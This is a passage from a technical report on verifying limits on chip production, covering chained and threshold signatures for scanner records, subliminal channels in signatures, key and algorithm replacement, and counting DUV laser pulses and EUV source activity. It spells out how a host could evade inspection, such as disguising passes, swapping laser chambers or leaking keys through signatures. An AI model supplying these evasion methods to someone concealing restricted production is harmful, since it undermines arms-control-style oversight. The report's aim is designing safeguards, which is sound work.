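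An inspector might want to be able to stop a scanner whose records had failed a check. But a host would wonder whether a connection that can stop the machine could also change its logs, which the report does not address. The report covers only EUV machines, which ASML says it has never shipped to China, but a Chinese factory with ASML's DUV scanners has little reason to assume that they are different. The factory could cut the connection to protect itself, which would also disable any safeguard that relied on it. The recording module should therefore be separate from the vendor's service link and unable to stop the scanner.

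### Simmons's chain of signatures

No single key holder would satisfy everyone, so the parties could share the task of signing. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer who had worked on treaty monitoring at Sandia for nearly two decades, published a way to do this in 1988. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* assumes that the host and the monitor distrust each other and that both will cheat if they can. Simmons chains together two or more private authentication channels, so each participant needs to trust only the part it contributed.

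The host, the inspector and the vendor could each put a chip in the same sealed module on a scanner. Each chip would generate its own key, and each party would have all three public keys. At 11:00, for example, the module would produce the record "scanner 14, 10:00 to 11:00, 270 passes".

1. The vendor's chip signs the record.
2. The inspector's chip signs the record together with the vendor's signature.
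3. The host's chip signs everything so far, and the host sends the result to the inspector.

The record stays readable throughout, so the host can see what it is sending. If the host falsely reports 170 passes, it can sign the record with its own key but lacks the other two signatures. If it bribes the vendor, it still lacks the inspector's. If the vendor and the inspector try to frame the host by reporting 370, they can't produce the host's signature, and a neutral government can see that it is missing. All three could forge a record together, but they would deceive only outsiders.

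The chain also protects against a defecting official. If the host publishes its own private key and claims that anyone could have signed the records, the other two signatures remain valid. According to Simmons, no party acting alone can weaken the others' confidence in the data.

A party can still cut off the data. If the agreement counts unrecorded hours as full production, the inspector has a reason to make its own chip fail and blame the host. The host could also damage the inspector's chip and blame the manufacturer. The parties would need to keep spare chips on site and jointly examine every failed one, and they may still disagree about the cause.

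The technical solution that Simmons considered complete and "in hand" covers only the data, because the paper assumes from the start that the measuring system works. Three chips that receive the same false signal will put three valid signatures on it. All three would also sit in the host's building, so a host that extracted both foreign keys could forge records alone, though it would have to defeat two different designs to do so.

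### Threshold signatures

A threshold signature is a modern relative of the chain. The parties split one private key into shares, and a set number of them must cooperate to sign. Take the toy RSA scheme again, with public key 3 and 33 and private key 7, in which the hash 4 has the signature 16. Suppose the host has the share 2, the vendor 4 and the inspector 1, which add up to 7. Each raises the hash to the power of its share and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

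Host: 4² gives 16
Vendor: 4⁴ gives 25
Inspector: 4¹ gives 4

Multiplying 16, 25 and 4 gives 1,600, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, and 16 is the correct signature. Without the inspector, the host and vendor get 16 × 25 = 400, which leaves 4. Cubing 4 leaves 31 instead of the hash, so the check fails. With real keys, the missing share is far too large to guess. Anyone who split the key, 7, into shares would know the whole key, so the parties should generate their shares jointly so that the complete key never exists anywhere.

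Other versions need only some of the shares, for example any two of three. Recording could then continue if one chip broke, but any two parties could forge the records. In the dispute of June 2026, the United States suspected both ASML and China, so it would not have accepted a scheme that let those two sign without it.

I would use a chain for the records. A threshold signature looks the same whichever holders took part, so it would not show whose share a forger had used. Thresholds are better suited to certificates and software approvals. If a new module needed approval from any five of seven member states, a group of four or fewer could not certify a fake one, and no single government could block the system by refusing to act.

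### Messages hidden in signatures

The host's own worry is that signatures it can't produce might carry secret messages. Simmons discovered this problem in a plan for counting American missiles. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) dates the episode to 1978, when the United States was considering a way to show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes trucks that would have shuttled 100 missiles and some dummy loads between the silos. A sealed unit in each silo would have reported "missile" or "no missile", and a Soviet cryptographic module would have authenticated the answer.

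Ten bits (yes-or-no digits) are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, so if the Soviet module could hide that many in its signature, Moscow would learn where the missiles were. The US National Security Agency (NSA) accepted the theory but thought the trick easy to prevent. The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost. One reader of the ScienceBlogs article doubts the treaty background and suspects that Simmons confused the Minuteman missile with the MX, but this doesn't affect the mathematics.

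The trick works because many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so the same message has many valid signatures. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, demonstrates it with a scheme by Taher ElGamal. In a toy version, the public numbers are 11, 2 and 8, and the private key is 3. To sign the message 5, the signer picks a secret number r and calculates two numbers, x and y:

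x = the remainder of 2^r after division by 11
y = the number for which 3x + ry leaves the same remainder as 5 after division by 10

With r = 3 the signature is (8, 7), and with r = 9 it is (6, 3). The host checks a signature (x, y) by calculating 8^x × x^y, which should leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, as 2⁵ does. Both signatures pass. But someone who knows the private key can recover r from the signature, so the signer could use r = 3 to mean "busy" and r = 9 to mean "idle". Simmons shows that the hidden channel can carry as much information as the open one, and that finding it is as hard as breaking the signature scheme.

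Even a receiver without the private key could read data hidden in the signatures. The module could hide ten bits in each signature by trying about 1,000 random numbers until the signature ended in those bits. If it signed a heartbeat every minute, it could leak a two-byte dose setting for each of 80 layers in just over two hours. It could also leak its own 256-bit private key in 26 minutes, after which the inspector could forge its signatures.

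The simplest remedy is a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. RSA does this if the designers leave out the optional random padding. In the toy RSA example, 16 is the only valid signature for the hash 4, so the module cannot choose between signatures.

If the scheme needs a random number, the host can help to choose it. In the ElGamal example, the module picks 2 and shows the host 2², which is 4. The host then picks 7 at random, and the module has to sign with r = 2 + 7 = 9. The host calculates 4 × 2⁷ = 512, which leaves the remainder 6, and checks that x is also 6. With large numbers, the host can't work out the module's number from the value it is shown. If it could, it would know r and could calculate the private key. The module could still refuse to finish when r gave certain results, but the host would notice the refusals.

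The host could also dismantle a random sample of the inspector's modules before accepting the rest. If five of the inspector's 20 modules were rigged and the host opened ten, it would have a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one rigged module. With only one rigged module, the chance falls to 50 per cent. The host would also have to recognise a hidden function in a chip, which may be very difficult.

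### Two networks that already manage keys

The International Monitoring System, which monitors for nuclear tests, has managed keys across many countries for years. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key signatures because many states would have to check the data. Craft, in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, then proposed managing the keys in a way similar to how companies were managing theirs.

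Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the monitoring system manages its signing keys. A security token at each station generates the key pair, and the station sends only the public key to a central certificate authority, through a portal run by the test-ban organisation's secretariat. The authority's certificates go into a directory that the organisation's data centre and the member states' centres can read. Revocation lists give the dates for which each certificate is valid.

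Every frame of data carries a signature, which both the national centres and the international centre check. If the check fails, the international centre does not use the data to detect events. The stations also check signatures on the commands they receive, such as an order to calibrate or to change a key, and authenticate every remote session. The equipment is in a locked vault or building with an intrusion switch, whose status goes to the data centre.

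A scanner safeguard could copy most of this, especially the signed commands and the right of every member to check the data itself. It should not copy the rule of discarding data when signatures fail. If the data centre discards one station's data, other stations may still have recorded the explosion, and analysts already compare stations with one another. Nobody else records what a scanner prints, so a host that was over its limit would benefit from having its records discarded.

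Revocation also needs a different rule, because a host could report its key stolen on the day an inspector found an embarrassing record and ask everyone to disregard what the key had signed. Revocation should therefore apply only from the date of the report, and records whose hashes had already reached the inspector should remain valid.

The test-ban organisation also sends inspectors into the field with tablets. *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, a conference poster by Mukhortova and Afonin, compares digital signatures with codes made from a shared secret key. The codes are faster and resist quantum computers but, like TLS traffic, can't be used as proof to a third party. They would use the codes for high-volume data and signatures for critical evidence. On a scanner, codes could protect the stream of readings from the sensor to the module, and signatures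 could protect the totals that leave the factory.

They also suggest signatures that only chosen parties can verify. A chipmaker might like these, since a rival who stole its production records could not be sure they were genuine. If the holder could convert such a signature into an ordinary one, the records would still be usable in a public dispute.

Europe's digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, are closer to the scanner problem in one respect, because the lorry's owner has a reason to cheat. The rules in *Appendix 11* require the recorder and the driver's smartcard to authenticate each other with RSA keys, and require downloaded data to be signed. Lohage, Eriksson and Schwinger (2017) describe a European root authority with national authorities beneath it, so each country certifies its own drivers' cards. This is tolerable for lorries, but a government under a chip limit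 would have a much stronger motive to certify a false device.

Good keys address only a small part of tachograph fraud. Of 1,060 convictions from when charts were on paper, about 70 per cent involved no tampering. Two drivers would meet halfway, swap lorries and put in new charts, so that each appeared to have stayed away overnight. About 20 per cent involved the power supply, cables, sensors or seals. Before the change to smartcards, Anderson warned in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* that the new system would be extremely vulnerable to mass card forgery and to manipulation of the system as a whole. By 2020, some drivers had more than one card. The equivalent for scanners would be a certificate for a machine that doesn't exist, or a second certificate for one that does, and checking signatures would not catch either.

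### Replacing keys and algorithms

A scanner can work for decades, but its cryptography may not stay secure that long. On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had independently discovered mathematical flaws in cryptography now used on the internet. They named no algorithms, are withholding their methods, and say there is no immediate threat to the public. The newer US post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

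Three days earlier the NSA had told the operators of sensitive US networks to speed up the same change. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, takes the wording to mean that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency already preferred the larger alternatives in its earlier guidance. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm from each family, so the ones it leaves out aren't necessarily insecure.

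Designers of a scanner safeguard should assume that Valsorda is right, because the damage would be severe if they wrongly dismissed his view. A host could take a module's public key from its certificate and calculate the private key without touching the module or breaking a seal. The same method would work on every module in the country. The test-ban stations also sign with elliptic curves, though Sandia's slides do not give the curve size.

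Old records would lose value too. The inspector could still compare them with hashes it received years ago, but a third party could no longer tell whether the host or the inspector had forged the records. To prevent this, the parties should time-stamp the old hashes again, using a stronger signature algorithm, while the old signatures are still hard to forge.

The newer standards may themselves need replacing. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had just published a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard. The method does not break ML-DSA in practice, and Valsorda calls the result completely theoretical. The joint statement says that it is unrelated to the newly announced weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described a more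 serious attack on HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, which no production system used.

Secrecy about weaknesses makes the choice of signature algorithm political. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses first, so the US, a possible inspector, now knows more than most hosts about which signatures are weak. China probably wouldn't accept an algorithm on American advice, and it may also know of weaknesses that it hasn't disclosed. Simmons's chain helps if each party also chooses its own algorithm. The host might use RSA, the vendor ML-DSA, and the inspector a scheme that depends only on a hash function, so a forger would have to break all three.

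Post-quantum signatures have two drawbacks for scanners. They are larger, with the strongest version of ML-DSA taking 4,627 bytes per signature compared with about 64 for an elliptic-curve signature. A heartbeat every minute with three of these ML-DSA signatures would take up about 7 gigabytes a year, which is still manageable. ML-DSA also normally uses a random number, which again lets the module hide messages in its signatures. It can run without one, but the host can't tell from a signature whether the module did so.

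Hurst argues that operators who keep equipment for decades must be able to change algorithms repeatedly without an outage. A module could generate a new key pair and sign the new public key with the old private key, but this works only while the old algorithm is secure. Once that algorithm is broken, an inspector would have to visit and register the new key in person.

The program that checks new software is harder to change, because it is part of the permanent start-up code. Its algorithm stays for the life of the module, so a signature scheme that depends only on a hash function looks like the safest choice. All three parties should have to sign each update, so that no single party can install software that miscounts. This requirement would let a party block the repair of a flaw it was exploiting, but the others could then refuse records from the old software after a fixed date.

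Thales, which makes tachograph cards, states that they cannot receive security updates once deployed. A driver's card lasts five years, and a workshop's card lasts one. If scanner modules also expired after five years, inspectors would replace about 70 a year across the estimated 350 or so immersion scanners in China, and each new module could use whatever algorithms the parties trusted by then.

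## Counting laser pulses in DUV scanners

A module with good keys can still sign a false signal, so the inspector also needs physical evidence from outside the record. On a DUV scanner, the obvious choice is the number of pulses the laser has fired. The scanner can't print without firing pulses, each pulse wears the laser slightly, and laser makers already count them to plan maintenance.

### From pulses to wafer passes

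In a 193-nanometre excimer laser, an electrical discharge between two long electrodes in a chamber of gas forms short-lived molecules of argon and fluorine, which emit ultraviolet light as they break apart. Each discharge produces one pulse. Rokitski, Rafac and colleagues, engineers at the laser maker Cymer, report that a typical pulse carries 5 to 20 millijoules and lasts 60 to 150 billionths of a second. One pulse is far too weak to expose the photoresist, so every point on the wafer must receive many. Cymer belongs to ASML and competes mainly with the Japanese company Gigaphoton.

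The scanner spreads each pulse over a slit-shaped patch, as wide as the field but only a few millimetres long in the scan direction. Successive patches overlap as the wafer moves. *Lithographic scanning exposure projection apparatus*, a 1999 ASML patent by Straaijer and De Jager, gives an example in which the slit is 8 millimetres long, measured where the light falls to half its full strength, and 10 millimetres long including its blurred edges.

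The laser has to start firing when the front edge of the slit reaches the field, and it can't stop until the back edge has left. In that time the wafer travels the length of the field plus the length of the slit. Dividing the distance by the scan speed gives the time, and multiplying by the laser's repetition rate gives the number of pulses:

pulses per field = repetition rate × (field length + slit length) ÷ scan speed

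Gigaphoton's *Next-Generation ArF Excimer Laser, Model GT63A* lists a rate of 6,000 pulses a second. The specifications for Nikon's *NSR-S635E*, an immersion scanner, give a field 33 millimetres long, 96 fields on a wafer and a scan speed of 900 millimetres a second. With a 10-millimetre slit, each field requires a 43-millimetre scan, which takes about 287 pulses (6,000 × 43 ÷ 900), or 27,500 for a wafer pass. The average speed is probably lower because layers that need more light run more slowly. At 800 millimetres a second, reasonable working figures are about 320 pulses a field and 31,000 a pass. The slit length is the least certain input because it comes from an old example, but each millimetre of error changes the result by only about 2 per cent.

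### Checking the figure against laser servicing

Laser makers measure part life in billions of pulses (Bp). Cymer (2017) stated that its earlier immersion lasers needed a service every 30 Bp, which busy factories reached in seven to eight months. At 31,000 pulses a pass, 30 Bp is about 970,000 passes, or about 130,000 a month.

That is about 4,300 wafers a day, well below the 6,600 that Nikon's scanner could print if it never stopped. ASML advertises more than 6,000 a day for its latest immersion machines. A busy factory with older machines and ordinary downtime could plausibly manage 4,300, so the formula seems about right. The check is loose, though, because if the true figure were 25,000 pulses a pass, the same service interval would imply about 5,300 wafers a day, which is also believable.

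Service intervals have lengthened since then, and parts wear out at different rates. The table converts some published lifetimes into wafer passes, at 31,000 pulses per pass, and into months, at the 4 Bp a month implied by Cymer's figures. Thomasnet gives the lifetimes for the GT61A, an older Gigaphoton laser, and *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* (2018) gives those for the newer GT65A. The line-narrowing module is a set of optics that restricts the light to a very narrow band of wavelengths.

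| Part or service | Life | Wafer passes | Months at 4 Bp a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier mirrors, GT61A | 12 Bp | 390,000 | 3 |
| Oscillator chamber, GT61A | 20 Bp | 650,000 | 5 |
| Amplifier chamber, GT61A | 30 Bp | 970,000 | 7.5 |
| Cymer service interval before the 2017 upgrade | 30 Bp | 970,000 | 7.5 |
| Cymer service interval after the upgrade | 40 Bp | 1.3 million | 10 |
| Chamber, GT65A (previously 60 Bp) | 70 Bp | 2.3 million | 17.5 |
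| Line-narrowing module, GT65A (previously 60 Bp) | 110 Bp | 3.5 million | 27.5 |

If a factory had upgraded a laser to a 40 Bp service interval, an inspector who saw one service and assumed a 30 Bp interval would underestimate production by a quarter. Even the right interval is only approximate, since Cymer (2018) reported more than 400 such upgrades within a year and said that most of the upgraded lasers were exceeding their target. By 2020 Cymer was offering a laser that could run for about a year between scheduled services. A pulse count is therefore much more useful than a count of services.

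### What loosens the link

**Dose and scan speed.** Different resists need different amounts of light. Straaijer and De Jager calculate the number of pulses each point needs by multiplying the dose by the area of the slit and dividing by the energy of one pulse. In their example, raising the dose from 20 to 25 millijoules per square centimetre raises the number of pulses from 28 to 35, so the scanner has to slow down by a fifth. A layer that the scanner has to print at 600 millimetres a second takes about 41,300 pulses a pass, compared with 27,500 at 900. A host could therefore make three fast passes and record them as two slow ones, since both use about the same number of pulses.

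**Pulse energy.** The same dose can come from many weak pulses or fewer strong ones. Rokitski and colleagues tested a laser at 11.6 to 23 millijoules and 1,500 to 6,000 pulses a second, and say these ranges cover most factory use. A host could double the energy, halve the repetition rate and keep the scan speed the same. Each pass would then use half as many pulses, so the host could make two passes for every one it recorded. This change would not necessarily look odd, because Nikon's *Light Source Innovations to Enhance Fab Productivity and Lower Cost of Ownership* (2009), an article by two Cymer managers, recommends adjusting the laser's power between layers to save money.

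The trick somewhat lowers the quality of the host's exposures. At 900 millimetres a second, each point would get about 27 pulses instead of 53, so random differences between pulses would average out less well. Some points might also get one pulse more than their neighbours, an error of nearly 4 per cent if the scanner did nothing to smooth it. But Straaijer and De Jager show that a scanner can keep the dose even with as few as 15 pulses a point by choosing the energy and speed carefully. The inspector should therefore record the energy of the pulses as well as their number, because a host that wants to expose more wafers at the same dose has to deliver more total light, however it divides that light into pulses.

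**Field layout.** Nikon's 96 fields include partial ones at the edge of the wafer. Only about 64 whole fields of 26 by 33 millimetres fit on a 300-millimetre wafer in a regular grid. Chipmakers usually print the partial fields too, because bare areas disturb later polishing and etching. A host making AI chips that each fill a whole field could skip the partial fields and use a third fewer pulses, at some risk to the chips near the edge. Smaller fields take more pulses for the same area, because every scan must also cover the length of the slit. Fields 25 millimetres long would take about 7 per cent more pulses than fields 33 millimetres long.

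**Calibration and warm-up.** Lasers also fire when no wafer is present, and no vendor appears to publish how often. Ten minutes of full-rate firing a day would use 3.6 million pulses, as many as about 116 passes, or nearly 3 per cent of a busy day's production. A host could hide real production by recording it as calibration or warm-up. One falsely recorded hour a day would cover about 700 passes, enough for some 3,200 finished wafers a year at 80 passes each. A detector near the reticle would not always reveal this, because some calibrations send light all the way to the wafer stage. Evidence that wafers were moving at the time would be more helpful.

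Factories strip and reprint wafers when a layer comes out badly, so one finished layer can take two passes. *Pulse stretcher for ArF immersion lithography reduces speckle* (Karlitskaya and Rao, 2020) mentions that some layers with tall structures need a double exposure. A host could record a single exposure as a double one and use the spare pulses on another wafer.

The working figure also applies only to 193-nanometre immersion machines. Cymer's 7000 Series 248-nanometre lasers fire 4,000 pulses a second, so a scanner using one would use about 20,600 pulses a pass at 800 millimetres a second. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:870*, a newer 248-nanometre scanner that prints 330 wafers an hour, has a laser with a variable pulse rate, so the inspector would need to know the actual rate for each layer.

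A pulse total therefore can't distinguish an honest factory from one producing up to twice as much as it reports. Recording when the pulses arrive would remove most of this uncertainty, because the laser fires one burst per field. Each burst lasts about 0.05 seconds at top speed, and the laser then pauses while the stages reverse direction for the next field. It pauses for longer when the scanner changes wafers. At 275 wafers an hour, a wafer takes about 13 seconds, and the laser fires for less than 5 of those seconds.

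The pattern of bursts is much harder to disguise than the total number of pulses. Stronger pulses would not reduce the number of bursts, and a fast pass recorded as a slow one would have bursts a third too short. A host that skipped the partial fields could match the total number of bursts by exposing three wafers with 64 fields each and recording two with 96, but the inspector would see three wafer changes instead of two.

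The inspector could also measure how many pulses each layer actually uses by watching the factory print ordinary wafers and recording the pulses, energy and bursts for each reticle. The host might change the settings after the visit, but chipmakers dislike this because they must retest the process each time. Suppose the inspector measures 31,000 pulses per pass and the host records 3,000 passes in a day, so the laser should have fired 93 million pulses. If the counter shows 155 million, the residual (the difference between the independent measurement and what the record implies) is 62 million pulses, or 2,000 passes.

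With that much information, calibration pulses would probably be the largest remaining source of error. If 3 per cent of a busy scanner's 1.55 million passes a year were unexplained, that would be about 46,500 passes, enough to make about 580 finished wafers. Whether an unexplained difference is suspicious depends on how much the count normally varies, which the inspector would have to learn from many ordinary days.

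### Who already counts pulses

Cymer has sold a service contract called OnPulse since at least 2008. Laser Focus World (2008) reported that chipmakers had put more than 900 of Cymer's 3,300 installed lasers on it. The contract included round-the-clock remote monitoring and maintenance by Cymer's engineers. It guaranteed that the cost per pulse would fall each year and that running costs would rise and fall with wafer production. This suggests customers pay by the pulse, or by something close to it.

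The data can also be very detailed. Cymer (2015) describes SmartPulse, a tool for OnPulse customers that captures the laser's main readings in real time, field by field. Cymer designed it to help chipmakers find faults, but its output is almost exactly the burst record an inspector would want. Gigaphoton's equivalent for the GT63A can connect to the chipmaker's own fault-detection system, where the host could edit the readings.

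A factory that pays by the pulse saves money if the counter reads low, and a host hiding production would also want a low count. Cymer therefore has a commercial reason to make undercounting difficult. It also has some leverage over its customers, and in 2017, for example, it offered the 40 Bp upgrade only to those on OnPulse. But to protect its revenue, Cymer only needs to make cheating more expensive than the service bill, and a state could spend far more than that to hide restricted chips. Cymer doesn't appear to have published how it protects the count.

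As with ASML's other data, the old readings may be the most useful. If Cymer has kept them, it may know how many pulses the lasers in many factories fired in the years before anyone proposed a limit on chip production.

### How independent the counter is

The existing pulse counter is probably much less independent of the host than it looks. The scanner's controller orders the pulses and the laser's controller fires them, so each may keep its own count, but both are in the host's factory. If the vendor's remote copy comes from the laser's controller, a host that altered the count there would also falsify the copy. A host could also freeze the counter for a few hours, replace the control board with one showing a lower count, or connect a spare laser to the scanner and leave the declared one idle.

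Changing the pulse count alone might not be enough. Rokitski and colleagues describe laser makers tracking the energy, wavelength and bandwidth of the light. A worn chamber generally needs a higher voltage to produce the same energy. If a host reported 20 billion pulses for a chamber that had fired 40 billion, the voltage would rise about twice as fast per reported pulse as the vendor expects, and a vendor that has watched thousands of lasers age might notice. The host would have to falsify the voltage too, while its own engineers kept a private set of true readings for maintenance.

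A separate counter would be safer, and simple to build. The inspector could seal a small light detector to the tube that carries the beam from the laser to the scanner, to pick up a little scattered light from each pulse. The detector would not connect to the scanner's wiring, so a chipmaker could have less reason to fear interference than with a tap on a fast data cable. A laser firing 6,000 pulses a second all year would produce about 190 billion pulses, a number that fits in 38 bits. A single secure chip could store that total and the times of recent bursts, and it should be unable to count backwards.

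The host could still cover the detector, or feed the scanner from another laser through an opening further along the tube. Covering the detector would make its count lower than the laser's own, and a fibre-optic seal around the tube would make it harder to connect another laser. To hide production completely, the host would have to make the inspector's detector undercount and falsify the laser controller's count by the same amount. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a detector on a working scanner.

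### Wear, gas and glass

Even if the host falsifies every counter, the pulses will still have left physical traces. These traces are less precise than a counter, but some would be hard to undo.

Each discharge erodes the electrodes in the laser's chamber, and their condition limits how long the chamber lasts. New electrodes in the GT65A raised its chamber's life from 60 to 70 Bp. An inspector could measure the electrodes of a chamber that engineers had removed and compare their wear with the chamber's reported pulse count. Vendors publish the life at which they replace a chamber, but not how much metal each billion pulses removes, and wear probably also depends on the voltage and the gas. Without the vendor's measurements, an inspector could perhaps distinguish a chamber that had fired 20 Bp from one that had fired 40, but not 38 from 40. The host could also use a second chamber for secret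 production and put the declared one back before a visit. Thomasnet lists easy module replacement among the advantages of Gigaphoton's lasers, so a trained team could probably make the swap, and only serial numbers and a record of spare parts would help expose it.

The laser's gas degrades as the laser fires, so the factory has to replace it regularly. According to the 2009 article by Cymer's managers, their XLR 640ix laser could run for up to 2 billion pulses between refills, 20 times as many as the company's earlier XLA lasers. Two billion pulses is about 65,000 wafer passes, or roughly two weeks' work for a busy scanner, whereas the older lasers needed a refill after about 3,200 passes. Refills have therefore become a much coarser measure of production.

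Refills are also easier to interpret now that the GT63A can calibrate its wavelength without fresh gas. Lasers used to need fresh gas for some calibrations, which had nothing to do with the number of wafers. An inspector could put a sealed flow meter on the gas line and compare the refills with the pulse count. Vendors presumably know very accurately how much gas their lasers use, but they publish only a maximum interval between refills. A host with too many refills could say that it had changed the gas early to protect quality. It could also bypass the meter by using an undeclared cylinder.

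The laser's own optics wear out too. Laser makers use calcium fluoride for the parts that transmit light, because most other materials degrade faster at 193 nanometres. Rokitski and colleagues describe two kinds of damage. Tiny clusters of calcium form inside the crystal, and the surface turns into calcium carbonate. They say the damage eventually limits how long a module lasts. A laboratory could examine a removed window for both, but it would need reference windows of known age to estimate the number of pulses. At 4 Bp a month, it takes over two years to age one to 100 Bp. The damage also depends on pulse energy, so a window from a laser that fired fewer, stronger pulses could look much older than its count suggests. This would work against a host that had raised the pulse energy to keep its count low.

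The scanner's lenses are harder to use as a record. They are mostly fused silica, a glass that slowly changes density under 193-nanometre light, which slightly changes how it bends the light. Researchers have measured this in samples, but nobody appears to have used it to estimate how many pulses an installed lens has received. Rokitski and colleagues say the risk of damage is much lower in the scanner than inside the laser, where the beam is narrower and the pulses are shorter. Laser makers are also reducing that risk. Karlitskaya and Rao report that a new set of mirrors in Cymer's XLR 960ix stretches each pulse from about 130 to over 400 billionths of a second. The longer pulses are meant to print smoother edges, but they also spread the energy out and so should damage the glass less.

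The scanner corrects for small changes in its lenses as they age, and ASML or Nikon would have to supply the history of those corrections. Even perfect measurements of the lens would show only the total light it had received over its life. If a host concealed a third of one year's production on a ten-year-old scanner, that total would be about 3 per cent higher than the scanner's records implied.

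## Metering the EUV light source

An EUV scanner, like a DUV scanner, makes its light in pulses that an inspector could try to count. The count is harder to interpret than on a DUV scanner because much of an EUV source keeps running when no wafer is under the light. The source also dirties a large mirror as it runs, and an inspector could have that mirror measured in a laboratory outside the host's control. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV scanner to China, so for now these methods would apply to factories in other countries, where ASML services the machines and could help.

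### From tin droplet to wafer

Gas pressure pushes molten tin through a fine nozzle, and vibrations break the jet into drops that merge in flight into an even stream of larger droplets. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019), a set of ASML slides on high-volume manufacturing, gives a droplet width of 27 thousandths of a millimetre and a speed of 80 metres a second. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice. A pre-pulse spreads the droplet into a target about 0.4 millimetres across, and the main pulse turns that target into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma gives off the 13.5-nanometre light.

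A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector faces the plasma and focuses the light through a small opening into the scanner. About ten more mirrors then carry it to the wafer, and each absorbs roughly a third of what reaches it. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) gives the share that gets through as about 2 per cent. Hydrogen flows through the source to slow the flying tin and carry it away, and a catcher collects the droplets that the laser misses.

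An inspector could therefore meter the source's running hours, the droplets, the laser shots, the tin it uses or the EUV light it delivers. Some of these follow the number of wafers exposed much more closely than others.

### What runs while the scanner waits

The droplet generator supplies a constant stream of tin droplets, whether or not a wafer is in place. In 2019 it ran for more than 700 hours on average, about a month, before it needed attention. Fomenkov's slides also describe a newer model that can be refilled without stopping the stream.

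The light comes in bursts, one for each field, as in a DUV scanner. According to Fomenkov and colleagues, the bursts typically take up 60 per cent of the time. But the laser may keep firing between them. *Method for LPP Drive Laser Output During EUV Non-Output Periods* (2013), a patent application, describes a sensor that detects each approaching droplet and a circuit that fires the laser after a set delay. If the controller changes the delay, the pulse misses the droplet. The laser probably keeps firing because a powerful laser stays steadier if it never pauses.

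ASML's *Method of timing laser beam pulses to regulate extreme ultraviolet light dosing* also uses deliberate misses to control the dose. Once a group of pulses has produced its planned amount of light, the system times the rest of the group to miss the tin droplets. The patent doesn't prove that ASML's current machines work this way, but Fomenkov's slides list a 10 per cent dose margin, which is power the source holds in reserve to keep the dose steady. An idle machine may therefore have tin flowing and its laser firing at full rate, in which case a count of droplets or laser shots would match that of a busy day.

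### From hours to wafer passes

ASML's latest commercial sources fire 60,000 times a second, or 216 million times an hour, according to *Our business strategy* in its 2025 annual report. To convert this into firings per wafer, the inspector needs the machine's speed. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) says that ASML's NXE:3800E prints 60 more wafers an hour than its predecessor. The predecessor printed 160, according to *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, Chen's forum summary of a talk by an ASML engineer. The NXE:3800E therefore prints 220 wafers an hour, which works out to about 980,000 firings for each wafer pass.

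This figure includes the time the scanner spends moving between fields or changing wafers. At 220 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 16.4 seconds. If the bursts fill 60 per cent of that time, the laser hits only about 590,000 droplets per pass. ASML would have to tell the inspector whether its counter records every droplet, every shot or only the hits, because this changes the estimated number of wafers by about two thirds.

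The conversion also changes with each generation of machine.

| Machine | Droplets a second | Wafers an hour | Droplets per wafer pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 50,000 | 125 | 1.44 million |
| NXE:3600D | 50,000 | 160 | 1.13 million |
| NXE:3800E | 60,000 | 220 | 0.98 million |
| Planned, around 2030 | 100,000 | 330 | 1.09 million |

The last row comes from a source that ASML demonstrated in April 2025. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that it delivered 1,000 watts of EUV light, while ASML's strongest industrial source now gives 600. The new source fires two pre-pulses and a main pulse at every droplet, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*. heise online's *EUV Lithography* therefore gives its rate as 300,000 laser shots a second. An inspector who mistook that number for the droplet count would overestimate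 production threefold.

Droplets per pass would barely change if ASML reaches both targets, but wafers per hour would rise by half. An inspector who kept using 220 wafers an hour for an upgraded machine would miss a third of its output. ASML's 2019 slides include an earlier upgrade that raised the NXE:3400B from 125 to 155 wafers an hour. Source hours give a true upper limit on output only if the inspector multiplies them by the fastest rate the machine could have reached.

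Such a limit can be far above a scanner's actual output. A source that ran all year at 220 wafers an hour would allow 1.93 million passes. Chen reports that between 92 and 102 EUV scanners exposed about 11 million wafers in the second quarter of 2021, or roughly 1,200 to 1,300 a day each. A scanner with a capacity of 125 wafers an hour that was available 85 per cent of the time could have exposed 2,550 a day. On that evidence, a limit based on hours would have been about twice the actual output.

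Part of the gap comes from what factories count as running time. *EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM* (Fomenkov, 2016) counts standby and engineering time as uptime, along with production. Dose also contributes, because ASML quoted the NXE:3600D's speed at 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and a layer that needs 60 takes twice as much laser time. If the 220-wafer machine's speed also assumes 30, it would process about 137 wafers an hour at 60. A host with many hours and few wafers could therefore have an innocent explanation, but it could also use that explanation to hide thousands of passes.

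### Weighing the tin

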